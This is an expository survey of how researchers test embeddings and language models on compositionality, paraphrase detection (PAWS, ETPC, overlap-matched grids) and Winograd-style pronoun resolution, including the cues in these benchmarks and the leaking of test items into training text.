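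The models did much better on an older kind of test. "Ran" is close in meaning to "gallop" in "the horse ran" and to "dissolve" in "the color ran", and the models usually placed each phrase nearer to the right word. But the test had only 16 combinations, and "horse" is related to "gallop" even without a verb. Yu and Ettinger suspected that the models relied on such a shortcut, because the models' scores followed the same pattern as in the tests that did not control for word overlap.

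Context helps models recognise that a word has changed its meaning. *Still a Pain in the Neck* (Shwartz and Dagan, 2019) recasts existing annotations as six classification tasks and tests static word vectors and the context-dependent vectors of ELMo, the first GPT and BERT on them. Some tasks test shifts in meaning, such as whether "carry on" in a sentence is a fixed expression or just a verb and a preposition. The context-dependent vectors did as well as people on these tasks. Others test meaning that a phrase leaves unsaid, such as that olive oil is made of olives but baby oil is made for babies. The best model remained far behind people on these.

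That gap was found in earlier models. According to Nagar and colleagues, a 2023 study found that GPT-3 could explain even unfamiliar compounds such as "chocolate crocodile", a crocodile-shaped piece of chocolate. However, GPT-3 answered in words, whereas Shwartz and Dagan had trained a small classifier on frozen vectors.

### Relations between words

Understanding the phrase "olive oil" requires knowing how olives and oil are related. The matrix test by Nedumpozhimana and colleagues, described earlier, measures how well word vectors express such relations linearly. Its error is the average of ‖Me‖² over the related pairs, where M is the fitted matrix and e is the two word vectors joined together. An error of 0 is a perfect fit, and an error above 1 means that the average for related pairs exceeds the minimum required of unrelated pairs.

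| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflections and derived words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts, such as a country's language | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Word meanings, such as part and whole | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Relations in which each word has one partner fit best. Opposites, which come close to this, had an error of about 0.33, while part-whole relations had errors from 1.11 to 1.30. As discussed earlier, the readout's joined vectors make relations with several partners harder to fit, so part of the difference comes from the readout rather than from what the models learned.

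Nedumpozhimana and colleagues also conclude that newer models encode relations more linearly, but the evidence is weak. GloVe, a pre-transformer method that gives each word a single fixed vector, also fits the grammatical relations perfectly and fits the factual ones almost as well. The transformers' vectors also have more than twice as many dimensions as GloVe's 300, which gives the matrix more parameters to fit the data.

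### Adding words together with their positions

Addition can reflect grammar if the parts are words in particular positions. *Syntax-guided Neural Module Distillation to Probe Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Pandey, 2023) builds sentence vectors step by step along the grammatical tree, with a small network, or module, for each grammatical rule. One module combines an article and a noun into a noun phrase, and another combines the noun phrase and the verb phrase into a sentence. The modules learn together to reproduce a transformer's vector for the whole sentence.

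If every module is linear, the result is still a sum with one term for each word. But each term depends on the word's place in the tree, so a noun contributes something different as a subject than as an object. The table shows the error on new sentences as a share of the average squared distance between two sentence vectors.

| Encoder | Linear modules | Modules with a hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
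| BERT, sentence marker | 0.765 | 0.625 |
| MPNet | 0.606 | 0.538 |
| GTR-T5, base | 0.541 | 0.499 |
| GTR-T5, large | 0.550 | 0.502 |
| GTR-T5, XL | 0.536 | 0.498 |

Pandey concludes that much of the composition along grammatical lines is linear, because the more powerful modules improve the fit only moderately. Encoder size made almost no difference. BERT's marker vector again came last, and it is the only vector from a model that was not trained as a sentence encoder.

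About half the error remains even in the best cases. The vectors may contain a lot that grammar does not determine, or the 273 modules may have had too little data, with 1,250 training sentences between them. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a plain average of the words, which is the comparison that matters most for roles. The average might reach a similar error, which would mean that the grammatical tree contributed little.

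### How a vector can be additive and almost ignore roles

Zhang and McCoy use a formula that makes the relation between the two questions clear. Each word has a vector f and each role a vector r. The sentence is the sum of the products of words and roles:

h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Take "mouse" as (1, 0), "cat" as (0, 1), the agent role as (1, 0.1) and the patient role as (1, −0.1). Then the two sentences are:

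| Sentence | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| The mouse chased the cat. | (1, 0.1, 1, −0.1) |
| The cat chased the mouse. | (1, −0.1, 1, 0.1) |

Both vectors are exact sums of their parts. A linear probe can always find the agent, because the second number is positive if the mouse is chasing and negative if the cat is. But the cosine between the two sentence vectors is 0.98, and a prediction that ignores roles, (1, 0, 1, 0), has a cosine of 0.995 with either of them.

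High additivity, low sensitivity to reversals and nearly perfect probes are compatible because the two role vectors are nearly the same. Changing a word's role hardly moves the sentence vector, whereas changing the word moves it a lot. Tests of additive structure and cosine similarity both mostly measure this large effect of the words, which is why a reversal can look like a near-copy under cosine similarity. The small difference between the roles affects a readout, such as a probe, only if the readout gives it a large weight.

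In the probing experiments described earlier, Zhang and McCoy identified the subject from EmbeddingGemma's vectors 99.8% of the time and the object 99.9% of the time. For ModernBERT, the figures were 99.3% and 96.5%. All the sentences were active, though, so word order alone could explain these scores.

They also showed that sentence vectors support analogies. In ModernBERT, changing one subject into another shifted the vector in nearly the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence, with an average cosine of 0.89 between the shifts. A bag-of-words model would do this perfectly. A more revealing test would compare the shift from "actor" to "linguist" as subject with the shift from the same change as object. If the two shifts were identical, the vectors would not encode grammatical roles.

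The formula fits language models less well than embedding models. It accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the vectors of the three embedding models, but only 64% to 74% of the variation in the vectors for the final full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo 2 13B and GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because the language models were not trained to represent the sentence in the full stop's vector.

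### From active to passive

The researchers also tested whether the word-role structure affects what these three language models write. The prompt was "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "actor". They replaced one internal vector with the corresponding vector from a prompt about a linguist and measured how far the answer moved towards "linguist". They then repeated this with vectors built from the formula. The effects of the two methods correlated at more than 0.999 across layers and token positions.

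The formula therefore captures information that the models use to choose their answer. But the test does not require them to understand the passive. The second sentence already mentions the student, so a model can answer correctly by repeating the other noun.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a stricter test, with invented verbs such as "blorked". People trained only on active sentences, learning from feedback which nouns could come before the verb and which could come after it. They then had to complete passive sentences, in which the nouns keep their roles but change position, so the active subject comes after "by". The researchers also fine-tuned small language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Pythia (2.8 billion), on the same active sentences. A model that learned only positions from those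 sentences would put the nouns in the wrong places in the passive.

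## Testing paraphrase

A test of paraphrase can mislead because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase may share no words with the original. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives examples of both. The table compares three sentences adapted from these examples with "Do not postpone what you seek to do". The overlap figures are not from the thesis, but they use the same measure as those for the lawyer and the author.

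| Sentence | Same meaning? | Lexical overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do postpone what you seek to do. | no | 0.86 |
| Do not delay what you seek to accomplish. | yes | 0.67 |
| Avoid procrastination. | yes | 0.00 |

A score that only counted shared words would rank the reversal as the best paraphrase. The same score would look excellent on a test whose paraphrases happened to share more words than its other pairs. Neither result would measure meaning. To avoid both errors, a test needs paraphrases and non-paraphrases with about the same word overlap.

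### What replacing one word can test

FN+, the recast paraphrase set, meets this condition almost perfectly. Each hypothesis differs from its text by one word, whatever its label, so counting shared words barely helps a model. The model has to judge whether the new word fits that particular sentence, which is part of paraphrase, though many of the swaps break the grammar, as described earlier.

The same design leaves most kinds of paraphrase untested. No FN+ pair reorders a sentence, turns a noun into a verb or says the same thing in entirely different words. A model could do well on FN+ and still fail to match "Avoid procrastination" with "Do not postpone what you seek to do".

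The Extended Paraphrase Typology Corpus (ETPC), which Wahle uses, gives an idea of how much is missing. Its annotators marked each change between paired news sentences with one of 26 types. The printed counts add up to about 15,500 changes, excluding unchanged passages and passages that are not paraphrases. About 5,500 of these changes (36%) replace an expression with another of similar meaning, and some of those replace more than one word. Another 31% add or delete something.

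### PAWS: the same words in another order

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) also kept word overlap high but changed the word order. Its motivating example pairs "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York", which has the same words but a different meaning. Existing datasets contained few such pairs. Of the 400,000 pairs in Quora Question Pairs, only about 1,000 consisted of questions with the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A model trained on that dataset could therefore learn to treat any two questions with the same words as paraphrases.

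Zhang and colleagues made new pairs from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. A program tagged every word with its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation, to turn each sentence into a template. The program then refilled the template with the sentence's own words, so that "New York" could only go where a place belonged. A language model scored the candidates, and the program kept the best new sentence if it was nearly as probable as the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences yielded a usable swap.

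People then corrected or rejected ungrammatical sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four raters agreed. Most swaps had changed the meaning, so 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases.

Zhang and colleagues therefore needed more true paraphrases for the Wikipedia part. They translated sentences into German and back, and kept results that shared nearly all their words with the original. Raters accepted 94.9% of these as paraphrases. But a model could now separate the classes fairly well by checking whether two sentences had *exactly* the same words. They reduced this problem by also pairing swapped sentences with back-translations of their originals, to get non-paraphrases with slightly different words. The finished collection has 108,463 pairs.

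"PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling" tested six models, first trained on the ordinary Quora pairs and then on those pairs plus about 12,000 from PAWS. The last column shows results for models trained and tested on the Wikipedia part of PAWS. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Compares words across the two sentences | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS-Quora, before | PAWS-Quora, after | PAWS-Wikipedia |
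| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | no | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
| Two-way LSTM | no | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| ESIM | no | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| DecAtt | yes | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
| DIIN | yes | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| BERT | yes | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 |

Before training on PAWS, all six models did about as well as always answering "paraphrase", which would score 31% on the Quora part as a whole. After training, BERT reached 85.0%, with no loss on the ordinary pairs. ESIM and DecAtt gained nearly 30 points or more on the Quora pairs but still did no better than always answering "not a paraphrase", which would score about 69% on the Quora part and 56% on the Wikipedia part. The bag-of-words model scored 55.8% on the Wikipedia part, exactly what that constant answer would score, even though this version also recorded pairs of neighbouring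 words.

BERT and DIIN can match individual words in one sentence with words in the other, so their scores don't show that a separate vector for each sentence would preserve its meaning. The two-way LSTM does test sentence vectors, because it encoded the sentences separately and called them paraphrases if the cosine of their vectors was above 0.5. After extra training on 656,000 automatically labelled Wikipedia pairs, its score rose from 71.1% to 80.8%, while the bag-of-words model stayed at 55.6%. A single vector can evidently keep enough information about word order for cosine to use, if the model is trained on pairs that require it.

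Some of what the models learned was specific to the source of the training pairs. On PAWS's Wikipedia test, DIIN scored 46.0 without training on any PAWS pairs, 70.5 after training on PAWS's Quora pairs, and 92.9 after training on its Wikipedia pairs.

PAWS is no longer a hard test for systems that read both sentences together. With the extra Wikipedia training, BERT reached 91.9% in 2019. Wahle reports that LLaMA, a language model from 2023, exceeded the human performance published for PAWS when its prompt included examples of different types of paraphrase. PAWS is still hard for encoders that embed each sentence separately and are compared by cosine.

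### Five encoders with good benchmark scores

Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker (2023), in *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders*, tested five encoders: InferSent, Sentence-BERT (SBERT), the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), the multilingual encoder LASER, and Doc2vec, an early method from 2014. They first ran SentEval, a standard benchmark that trains classifiers on sentence vectors for tasks such as sorting film reviews. Then they compared average cosines for paraphrases, non-paraphrases and randomly chosen, unrelated sentences, without training a classifier on these pairs.

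| Encoder | SentEval average | Quora, paraphrases | Quora, others | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others | PAWS, unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBERT | 86.9 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| InferSent | 85.6 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| USE | 83.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| LASER | 72.0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Doc2vec | 52.4 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

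SBERT's cosine similarity is 0.31 higher for paraphrases than for other pairs on Quora, but only 0.01 higher on PAWS. It therefore scores a scrambled sentence with a different meaning almost as high as a paraphrase, while unrelated sentences score about 0.01. Mahajan and colleagues nevertheless judged that SBERT and USE passed the paraphrase test, based on Quora and a set of news sentences, the two sets where word overlap can help.

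Their second test replaced one, two or three verbs or adjectives with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. For SBERT on Wikipedia sentences, the average cosine with the original was 0.964 after one replacement, 0.928 after two and 0.892 after three. Replacing two words moved the vector further than the scrambling in PAWS did, although synonyms should preserve the meaning and most of the scrambling had changed it. This comparison is rough because the samples differ. The program also chose synonyms without checking that they fitted the sentence (FN+ has human ratings for this), so some of the drop may reflect real changes in meaning.

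LASER had the highest cosines on this test, which Mahajan and colleagues counted in its favour. But LASER gives even unrelated sentences cosines of 0.50 to 0.61, so it scores synonyms highly partly because its cosines are generally high.

The last two tests checked whether an encoder places a paraphrase closer to the original sentence than an altered version. One test replaced a word with its antonym, and the other swapped three random pairs of words. All five encoders failed both tests, and for most sentences the altered version was closer. Unequal word overlap would produce this result on the Quora and news sentences, because an antonym changes one word and an ordinary paraphrase changes several. PAWS is a fairer source because its paraphrases also keep nearly all the original words. The four newer encoders failed there too. Only Doc2vec often placed the PAWS paraphrase closer to the original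 than the antonym version, and the researchers could not explain why.

Another weakness of the jumbling test is that it isn't obvious how far jumbling should move a sentence's vector. "Levin's attorney to Bo Hitchcock, declined, comment last Friday" is ungrammatical, but a reader can still guess what it was meant to convey. A PAWS swap is a better test of word order because it produces a grammatical sentence with a definite meaning.

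A larger follow-up, *ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), tested 13 encoders, eight of them from larger models such as Llama 3 and Mistral. It added a criterion that a sentence with a negation should stay close to a paraphrase without one. None of the encoders met all five criteria, although OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 averaged 90.2% on SentEval and most of the others scored above 80%. Most of the eight were plain language models not trained to produce sentence vectors, so their failure on cosine similarity is weak evidence about encoders adapted from such models.

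The follow-up also tried to correct for encoders that give even unrelated sentences high cosines. It multiplied each encoder's synonym scores by one minus its average cosine for unrelated sentences. With one synonym substituted in a Wikipedia sentence, the adjusted score was 0.909 for SBERT, 0.427 for LASER and 0.005 for the language model Bloom. This correction is too strong, because an encoder whose cosines all lie between 0.99 and 1 would score near zero even if it ranked every paraphrase above every other pair. Measuring how well an encoder ranks paraphrases above other pairs avoids the problem.

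### Crossing meaning with overlap

PAWS covers only pairs with high overlap. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) instead collects paraphrases with as little overlap as possible. To separate the effects of wording and meaning, a researcher needs both paraphrases and non-paraphrases of the same sentence, with high-overlap and low-overlap examples of each.

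Scott Frias built such a set in August 2026 for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Each starting sentence, or anchor, has four variants. The table illustrates the design with invented variants of the anchor "Withhold the drug from patients with chest pain".

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same meaning | Withhold the drug from patients who have chest pain. | Anyone whose chest hurts must not get this medicine. |
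| Opposite meaning | Administer the drug to patients with chest pain. | Anyone whose chest hurts should get this medicine. |

People who write test pairs without this grid tend to write only reversals (bottom left) and restatements (top right). Frias's first handwritten set failed a check for equal overlap. He then had a language model generate the pairs and matched their overlap for each anchor before running any encoder.

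The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Take the cosine s of a random pair with the same meaning and the cosine t of a random pair with opposite meanings. Then

AUROC = P(s > t) + ½ P(s = t)

Suppose the same-meaning pairs have cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 and the opposite-meaning pairs have cosines of 0.8 and 0.6. The same-meaning pair is higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. Only the order of the cosines counts, so it doesn't matter whether an encoder's scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0.99 to 1.

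Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoders on two tasks. When he compared only high-overlap reversals with low-overlap restatements, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations, meaning every reversal had a higher cosine than every restatement, and at most 0.04 in the rest. When he included reversals and restatements at both levels of overlap, and compared pairs only with others at the same level, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815, with medians of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks. Most configurations therefore distinguished restatements from reversals fairly well once overlap was controlled.

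The encoders' cosines reflected wording much better than meaning. Frias also measured how well cosine separated high-overlap from low-overlap pairs with the meaning held fixed, and the AUROC was at least 0.975 in every case. The best cut-off between same and opposite meanings therefore depends on overlap, and it shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine between the low-overlap and high-overlap columns of the grid. A cosine that indicates the same meaning when two sentences are worded differently may indicate opposite meanings when their wording is nearly the same.

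The hardest comparison was between complete reversals and paraphrases at an overlap of about 0.72. The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, both scored about 0.90 on one task, and scored 0.79 and 0.82 on the other. Eight of the 18 comparisons of this kind were clearly above chance.

The study is small, with ten pairs per task in each cell, and most of the confidence intervals for single levels of overlap include chance. One language model wrote the pairs and one person labelled them, and nearly all are short instructions about software or clinical work. Frias works at a small independent lab, and nobody has yet repeated the study. The collapse of the backwards result is convincing because it happened in all 18 combinations, but the ranking of individual encoders could easily change with other sentences.

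Larger studies also show that word overlap distorts such tests. PAWS shows this for trained classifiers, and Yu and Ettinger found it for phrases when they matched the number of shared words. A 2019 study by Blagec and others, which Frias cites, found that sentences with negations or antonyms had average cosines of 0.93 or more with their originals, higher than those of pairs that really were similar. Those sets were not matched for overlap, so the result may have the same cause as Frias's first result.

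It is less settled how well encoders do once overlap is matched. Mahajan and colleagues, with over a thousand PAWS pairs of each kind, found average gaps of at most 0.03. An average gap can't be converted into an AUROC, because even a gap of 0.01 could mean a good ranking if the cosines vary very little. The encoders and the changes to the sentences also differ. Replacing "withhold" with "administer" introduces a word with a different vector, whereas swapping New York and Florida introduces no new words. An encoder's vectors could reflect the first change but not the second, much as the language models in the previous section placed sentences with reversed roles close together.

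Two further studies suggest that negation affects vectors in ways that don't follow meaning. *PSF-Med* (2026) tests paraphrases of medical questions that were supposed to preserve the meaning. In BioClinicalBERT's vectors, paraphrases that changed how a negation was expressed lay at an average distance of 0.274 from the original, compared with 0.237 for paraphrases that replaced words. The study did not match the two kinds for word overlap, so the negation paraphrases may simply have changed more words. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares how vectors respond to negated sentences and to sentences with added noise. TF-IDF, a weighted count of words with no model of meaning, did better than expected. The alterations also had less effect on full-length web sentences than on short ones, perhaps because one changed word matters less among many.

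### Kinds of paraphrase

The grid controls how many words change but not how they change. Wahle argues that a yes-or-no label does not show which changes a model can handle, and his thesis tests this in two ways.

In the first, models had to identify the type of each change in ETPC. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the models after training on part of the corpus.

| Model | Paraphrase or not | Which of 26 types | Which of the broader groups |
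| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 74.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| DeBERTa | 83.0 | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.4 | 76.8 | 78.1 |

The drop from the first column to the second is unsurprising, since choosing among 26 answers is harder than choosing between two. In the third column, where only the group had to be right, scores were just one to three points higher than in the second. Most errors therefore crossed group boundaries, rather than confusing similar types such as two kinds of word substitution. The models often recognized that two sentences matched but could not identify what had changed.

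Wahle also concludes that learning the types improves ordinary paraphrase detection, but the comparison does not establish a gain because the scores before and after can't come from the same test set. DeBERTa's accuracy on the Quora pairs went from 90.8% to 93.0%, and its F1, which combines precision and recall for the paraphrases, from 76.2 to 90.6. Together, accuracy and F1 limit the share of pairs that can be paraphrases. The lower scores imply a share of at most 24%, and the higher scores imply at least 34%. The lower scores come from a public leaderboard, which apparently used different test pairs.

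The second experiment, led by Dominik Meier, tested whether a June 2023 version of ChatGPT could produce each paraphrase type on request. The model received a sentence and a definition of one change to make, and an annotator judged the result. The success rates below are averages over five ways of instructing or training the model, with 50 sentences per type.

| Requested change | Cases in ETPC | Success |
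| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the order of words or phrases | 857 | 82% |
| Reword several words together, with no word-by-word match | 152 | 82% |
| Replace an expression with a similar one, such as "policeman" with "police officer" | 4,138 | 78% |
| Add or delete something | 4,733 | 72% |
| Change the punctuation | 293 | 64% |
| Change the spelling or format, such as digits for words | 628 | 60% |
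| Change a word's category, such as "smiling policeman" to "policeman smiled" | 186 | 46% |
| Change an inflection, such as singular to plural | 606 | 40% |
| Move material into or out of a subordinate clause | 468 | 38% |
| Exchange a compact form for a longer one, such as "the city's mayor" for "the mayor of the city" | 888 | 34% |

With 50 sentences per type, differences of ten points mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is real. Meier and colleagues explain it by how much of the sentence a change affects. Replacing "policeman" affects nothing else, while turning "smiling" into a verb requires moving it, choosing the right tense and adding "and". Frequency does not seem to explain the gap, since the rarest type in the table is tied for the best score, though this assumes that ETPC reflects the models' training data.

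Most of ChatGPT's failures kept the meaning of the sentence. In 60% of them it made a different change from the one requested, in 21% it returned the sentence unaltered, and in only 17% did it change the meaning. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether the model could follow a grammatical instruction. It seemed worse at judging meaning. When the researchers gave it the annotators' guidelines and asked whether the pairs had the same meaning, it agreed with the annotators only 54% of the time. The 90.4% in the earlier table came from a version trained on similar pairs. Both versions are far behind the models of late 2026.

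Language models can also respond differently to two wordings of the same instruction. In another experiment, Wahle and his colleagues reworded the prompts for 120 tasks, one type of change at a time. Some types improved the results, with median gains of 6.7% for Mixtral 8x7B and 5.5% for Llama 3 8B, and changes to words and their forms helped most. A model that responded only to a prompt's meaning would have gained little from any of these changes, although picking the best of several wordings afterwards would produce some gain by chance.

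## Testing complex anaphora

DPR, the recast pronoun set, is built from pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. The difference changes what the pronoun refers to, so grammar and position don't help to identify the referent. The pairs follow the design of an older, harder test.

### From Winograd's example to WinoGrande

The best-known sentence pair comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers take "they" to be the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", readers choose the demonstrators. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a test of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as an alternative to the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom helped create the challenge, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

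Levesque excluded pairs in which a simple cue is enough to resolve the pronoun. One such pair is "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" (or "carcinogenic"), since pills cannot be pregnant. Another describes a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going fast or slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. Both sentences in a pair also had to sound so natural that a reader would hardly notice the ambiguity.

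Ernest Davis, who wrote most of these pairs, managed only about three an hour. One difficulty is that the order of names influences human readers too, sometimes more than knowledge does. If a text says that Ann has no children but Barbara has two sons, "Her children are in elementary school" is clearly about Barbara. If the text mentions Barbara first and Ann second, readers take "her" to mean Ann and are confused. The usual version of the test, WSC273, has only 273 sentences.

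Rahman and Ng collected the pairs behind DPR with help from students, as a step towards the Winograd Schema Challenge. They did not strictly exclude pairs that word associations could solve. Their system had reached 73.1% on these pairs by 2012, but progress on the harder problems was much slower. At the challenge's only competition, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, and the best scored 58%. In 2018 a rule-based system became the first to beat chance on the whole of WSC273, with 57.1%.

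A year later, language models had become so good at WSC273 that Keisuke Sakaguchi and others built a larger and supposedly harder set, WinoGrande. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, each with a blank instead of a pronoun and two candidates to fill it. To filter out items with giveaway wording, the researchers turned each item into a vector with RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, trained many linear classifiers on random parts of the data, and discarded items that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. After several rounds, 12,282 items remained.

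The filter often discarded one twin and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining items have no twin, so a model can again benefit from cues that would cancel out across a pair. They also found items that break Levesque's rules. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one or the other "were square", and the model must choose which, although the sentence has already described the tablecloths as square.

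### What recasting changes

A DPR hypothesis repeats everything in its text except the pronoun, so a model with enough world knowledge can judge it without the text. A model that has learned that pies don't die can reject White and colleagues' hypothesis "The bird ate the pie and the pie died" without working out what "it" referred to. Barring labelling errors, the more plausible hypothesis is always the entailed one, because plausibility determines the referent in each twin. A high score on recast DPR would therefore be evidence of world knowledge, but not of pronoun resolution.

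The chance scores of the early encoders are no easier to interpret. Resolving the pronoun takes the same knowledge about birds and pies as answering by plausibility, plus the ability to link "it" to one of the candidates. An encoder that couldn't link pronouns at all would score 50%, but so would one that linked them perfectly wherever grammar determines the referent and lacked knowledge about pies. The scores suggest that the knowledge was missing or that the classifier couldn't use it, but they don't show whether the encoders could handle reference.

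Distinguishing errors of reference from errors of knowledge requires items that test only one of the two. In "The boy thanked the girl because she had helped", gender alone shows who had helped, so an error would point to a problem with reference. "The pie died" contains no pronoun, so it tests only knowledge.

Recasting also removes the comparison between candidates. An inference model receives one hypothesis at a time and must determine whether it is plausible enough to count as entailed, while Rahman and Ng's system only had to rank the two candidates.

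Results on WNLI, another recast set, suggest that the format matters. WNLI turns Winograd schemas into inference pairs with shorter hypotheses, such as "The demonstrators feared violence", and has only 634 training examples. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on it than always giving the most common label. In 2019, Kocijan and others turned the pairs back into a choice between candidates and reached 74.7%, also with BERT. They had also trained BERT on additional pronoun examples, so the format explains only part of the gain. Choosing between candidates does not always help much. A 2018 system that used InferSent and trained on DPR did so and scored only 56% on WSC273.

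### How language models came to solve the schemas

The methods that worked let a language model compare the candidates. Such a model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. In one common version, researchers put a candidate c in the pronoun's place and add up the log-probabilities of the words that follow it:

score(c) = Σ log P(word | all earlier words, with c in place of the pronoun)

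The candidate with the higher score is the model's answer. For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", the test is whether "is too large" is more likely after "because the trophy" or after "because the suitcase". Both scores are sums over the same words, so it doesn't matter which candidate is the more common noun.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. Most come from Kocijan and colleagues' survey, but the GPT-4 and Gemma 2 scores come from *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025). Not all the systems used the scoring method above.

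| Year | Model | Further training for the task | WSC273 | WinoGrande |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | LSTM language models | none | 63.7 | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | none | 70.7 | – |
| 2019 | BERT | pronoun examples, including DPR | 72.5 | – |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | none | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| 2021 | T5 | WinoGrande and other common-sense data | – | 91.3 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | none | – | 87.5 |
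| 2024 | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | none | – | 83.7 |
| | People | | about 92 | 94 |

GPT-4 and Gemma 2 are well behind the models of late 2026, so their WinoGrande scores are not the upper limit for language models. T5 was already within three points of human performance in 2021, so the set has little room left to separate strong models.

These results also provide little evidence about sentence vectors, because the models processed the sentence and a candidate together, and several had further training on the task. No one predicted the referent from a frozen vector of the original sentence, the approach Poliak and colleagues had tried with translation encoders.

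### Cues in the sentences

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, doubted that the high scores reflected common sense. They took a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande and gave it damaged sentences that nobody should be able to solve. One version deleted both candidates, and the other kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. They also introduced a stricter score that counts a pair of twin sentences only if the model gets both right.

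| Input | Sentences right | Pairs right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WSC273, full sentence | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| WSC273, candidates deleted | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| WSC273, only the part with the pronoun | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| WinoGrande, full sentence | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| WinoGrande, candidates deleted | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| WinoGrande, only the part with the pronoun | 53.1 | 22.3 |
| Chance | 50 | 25 |

On WSC273, a model could reach 65% accuracy using only the part of the sentence that contains the pronoun. Answering 30% of the items correctly and guessing the rest would give the same score. Some of those correct answers may rest on real knowledge, for instance that demonstrators advocate violence more often than councilmen do, but a model can apply that knowledge without working out who refused whom a permit. WinoGrande's filter seems to have removed most such cues.

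On full WSC273 sentences, the per-sentence and strict scores are consistent with 244 correct sentences out of 272 and 108 correct pairs out of 136. If those counts are right, the model got exactly one twin right in each of the other 28 pairs. It chose the same candidate for both twins in those pairs, so the word that should have changed its answer had no effect on its choice.

Obvious word associations don't explain the high score. An earlier study found 37 WSC273 sentences that people could solve by association, such as one in which either a roof or a fallen tree needs to be "repaired". Without those sentences, RoBERTa scored 89.5%, almost the same as before.

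Elazar and colleagues also tested models' knowledge before any training on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the right candidate and hid the key word, as in "because the trophy is too …", so that the model had to choose between "large" and "small". Under the strict score, popular models of the time did no better than chance. This version contains no pronoun, so the failure lies in knowledge or its use, not in resolving reference. The researchers concluded that much of the apparent common sense came from the large training set. GPT-3's 88.3%, achieved without such a training set, is evidence against extending that conclusion to larger models.

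### Leaked items and new wording

GPT-3's score has a different problem, because its training text included some of the WSC273 questions. The sentences have been on the web for years. According to figures collected by Gevers and colleagues, 58.2% of them occur in RedPajama and about 30% in The Pile, two large open collections of training text. By contrast, searches found only 1.1% of WinoGrande's validation items online, and GPT-4's developers reported about 0.9% in a sample from their data. Gevers and colleagues also matched benchmark items with training data themselves and concluded that memorisation has a minimal effect on WinoGrande scores.

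They then tested whether new wording affected models' accuracy. They had five language models paraphrase WinoGrande's validation sentences so that the blank came at the end, chose the best version of each by hand and corrected 433 of them. All ten models they tested were less accurate on the paraphrases. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 78% to 70%, its 7-billion version from 69% to 58%, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion from 74% to 68%. The researchers conclude that WinoGrande overestimates the models' reasoning.

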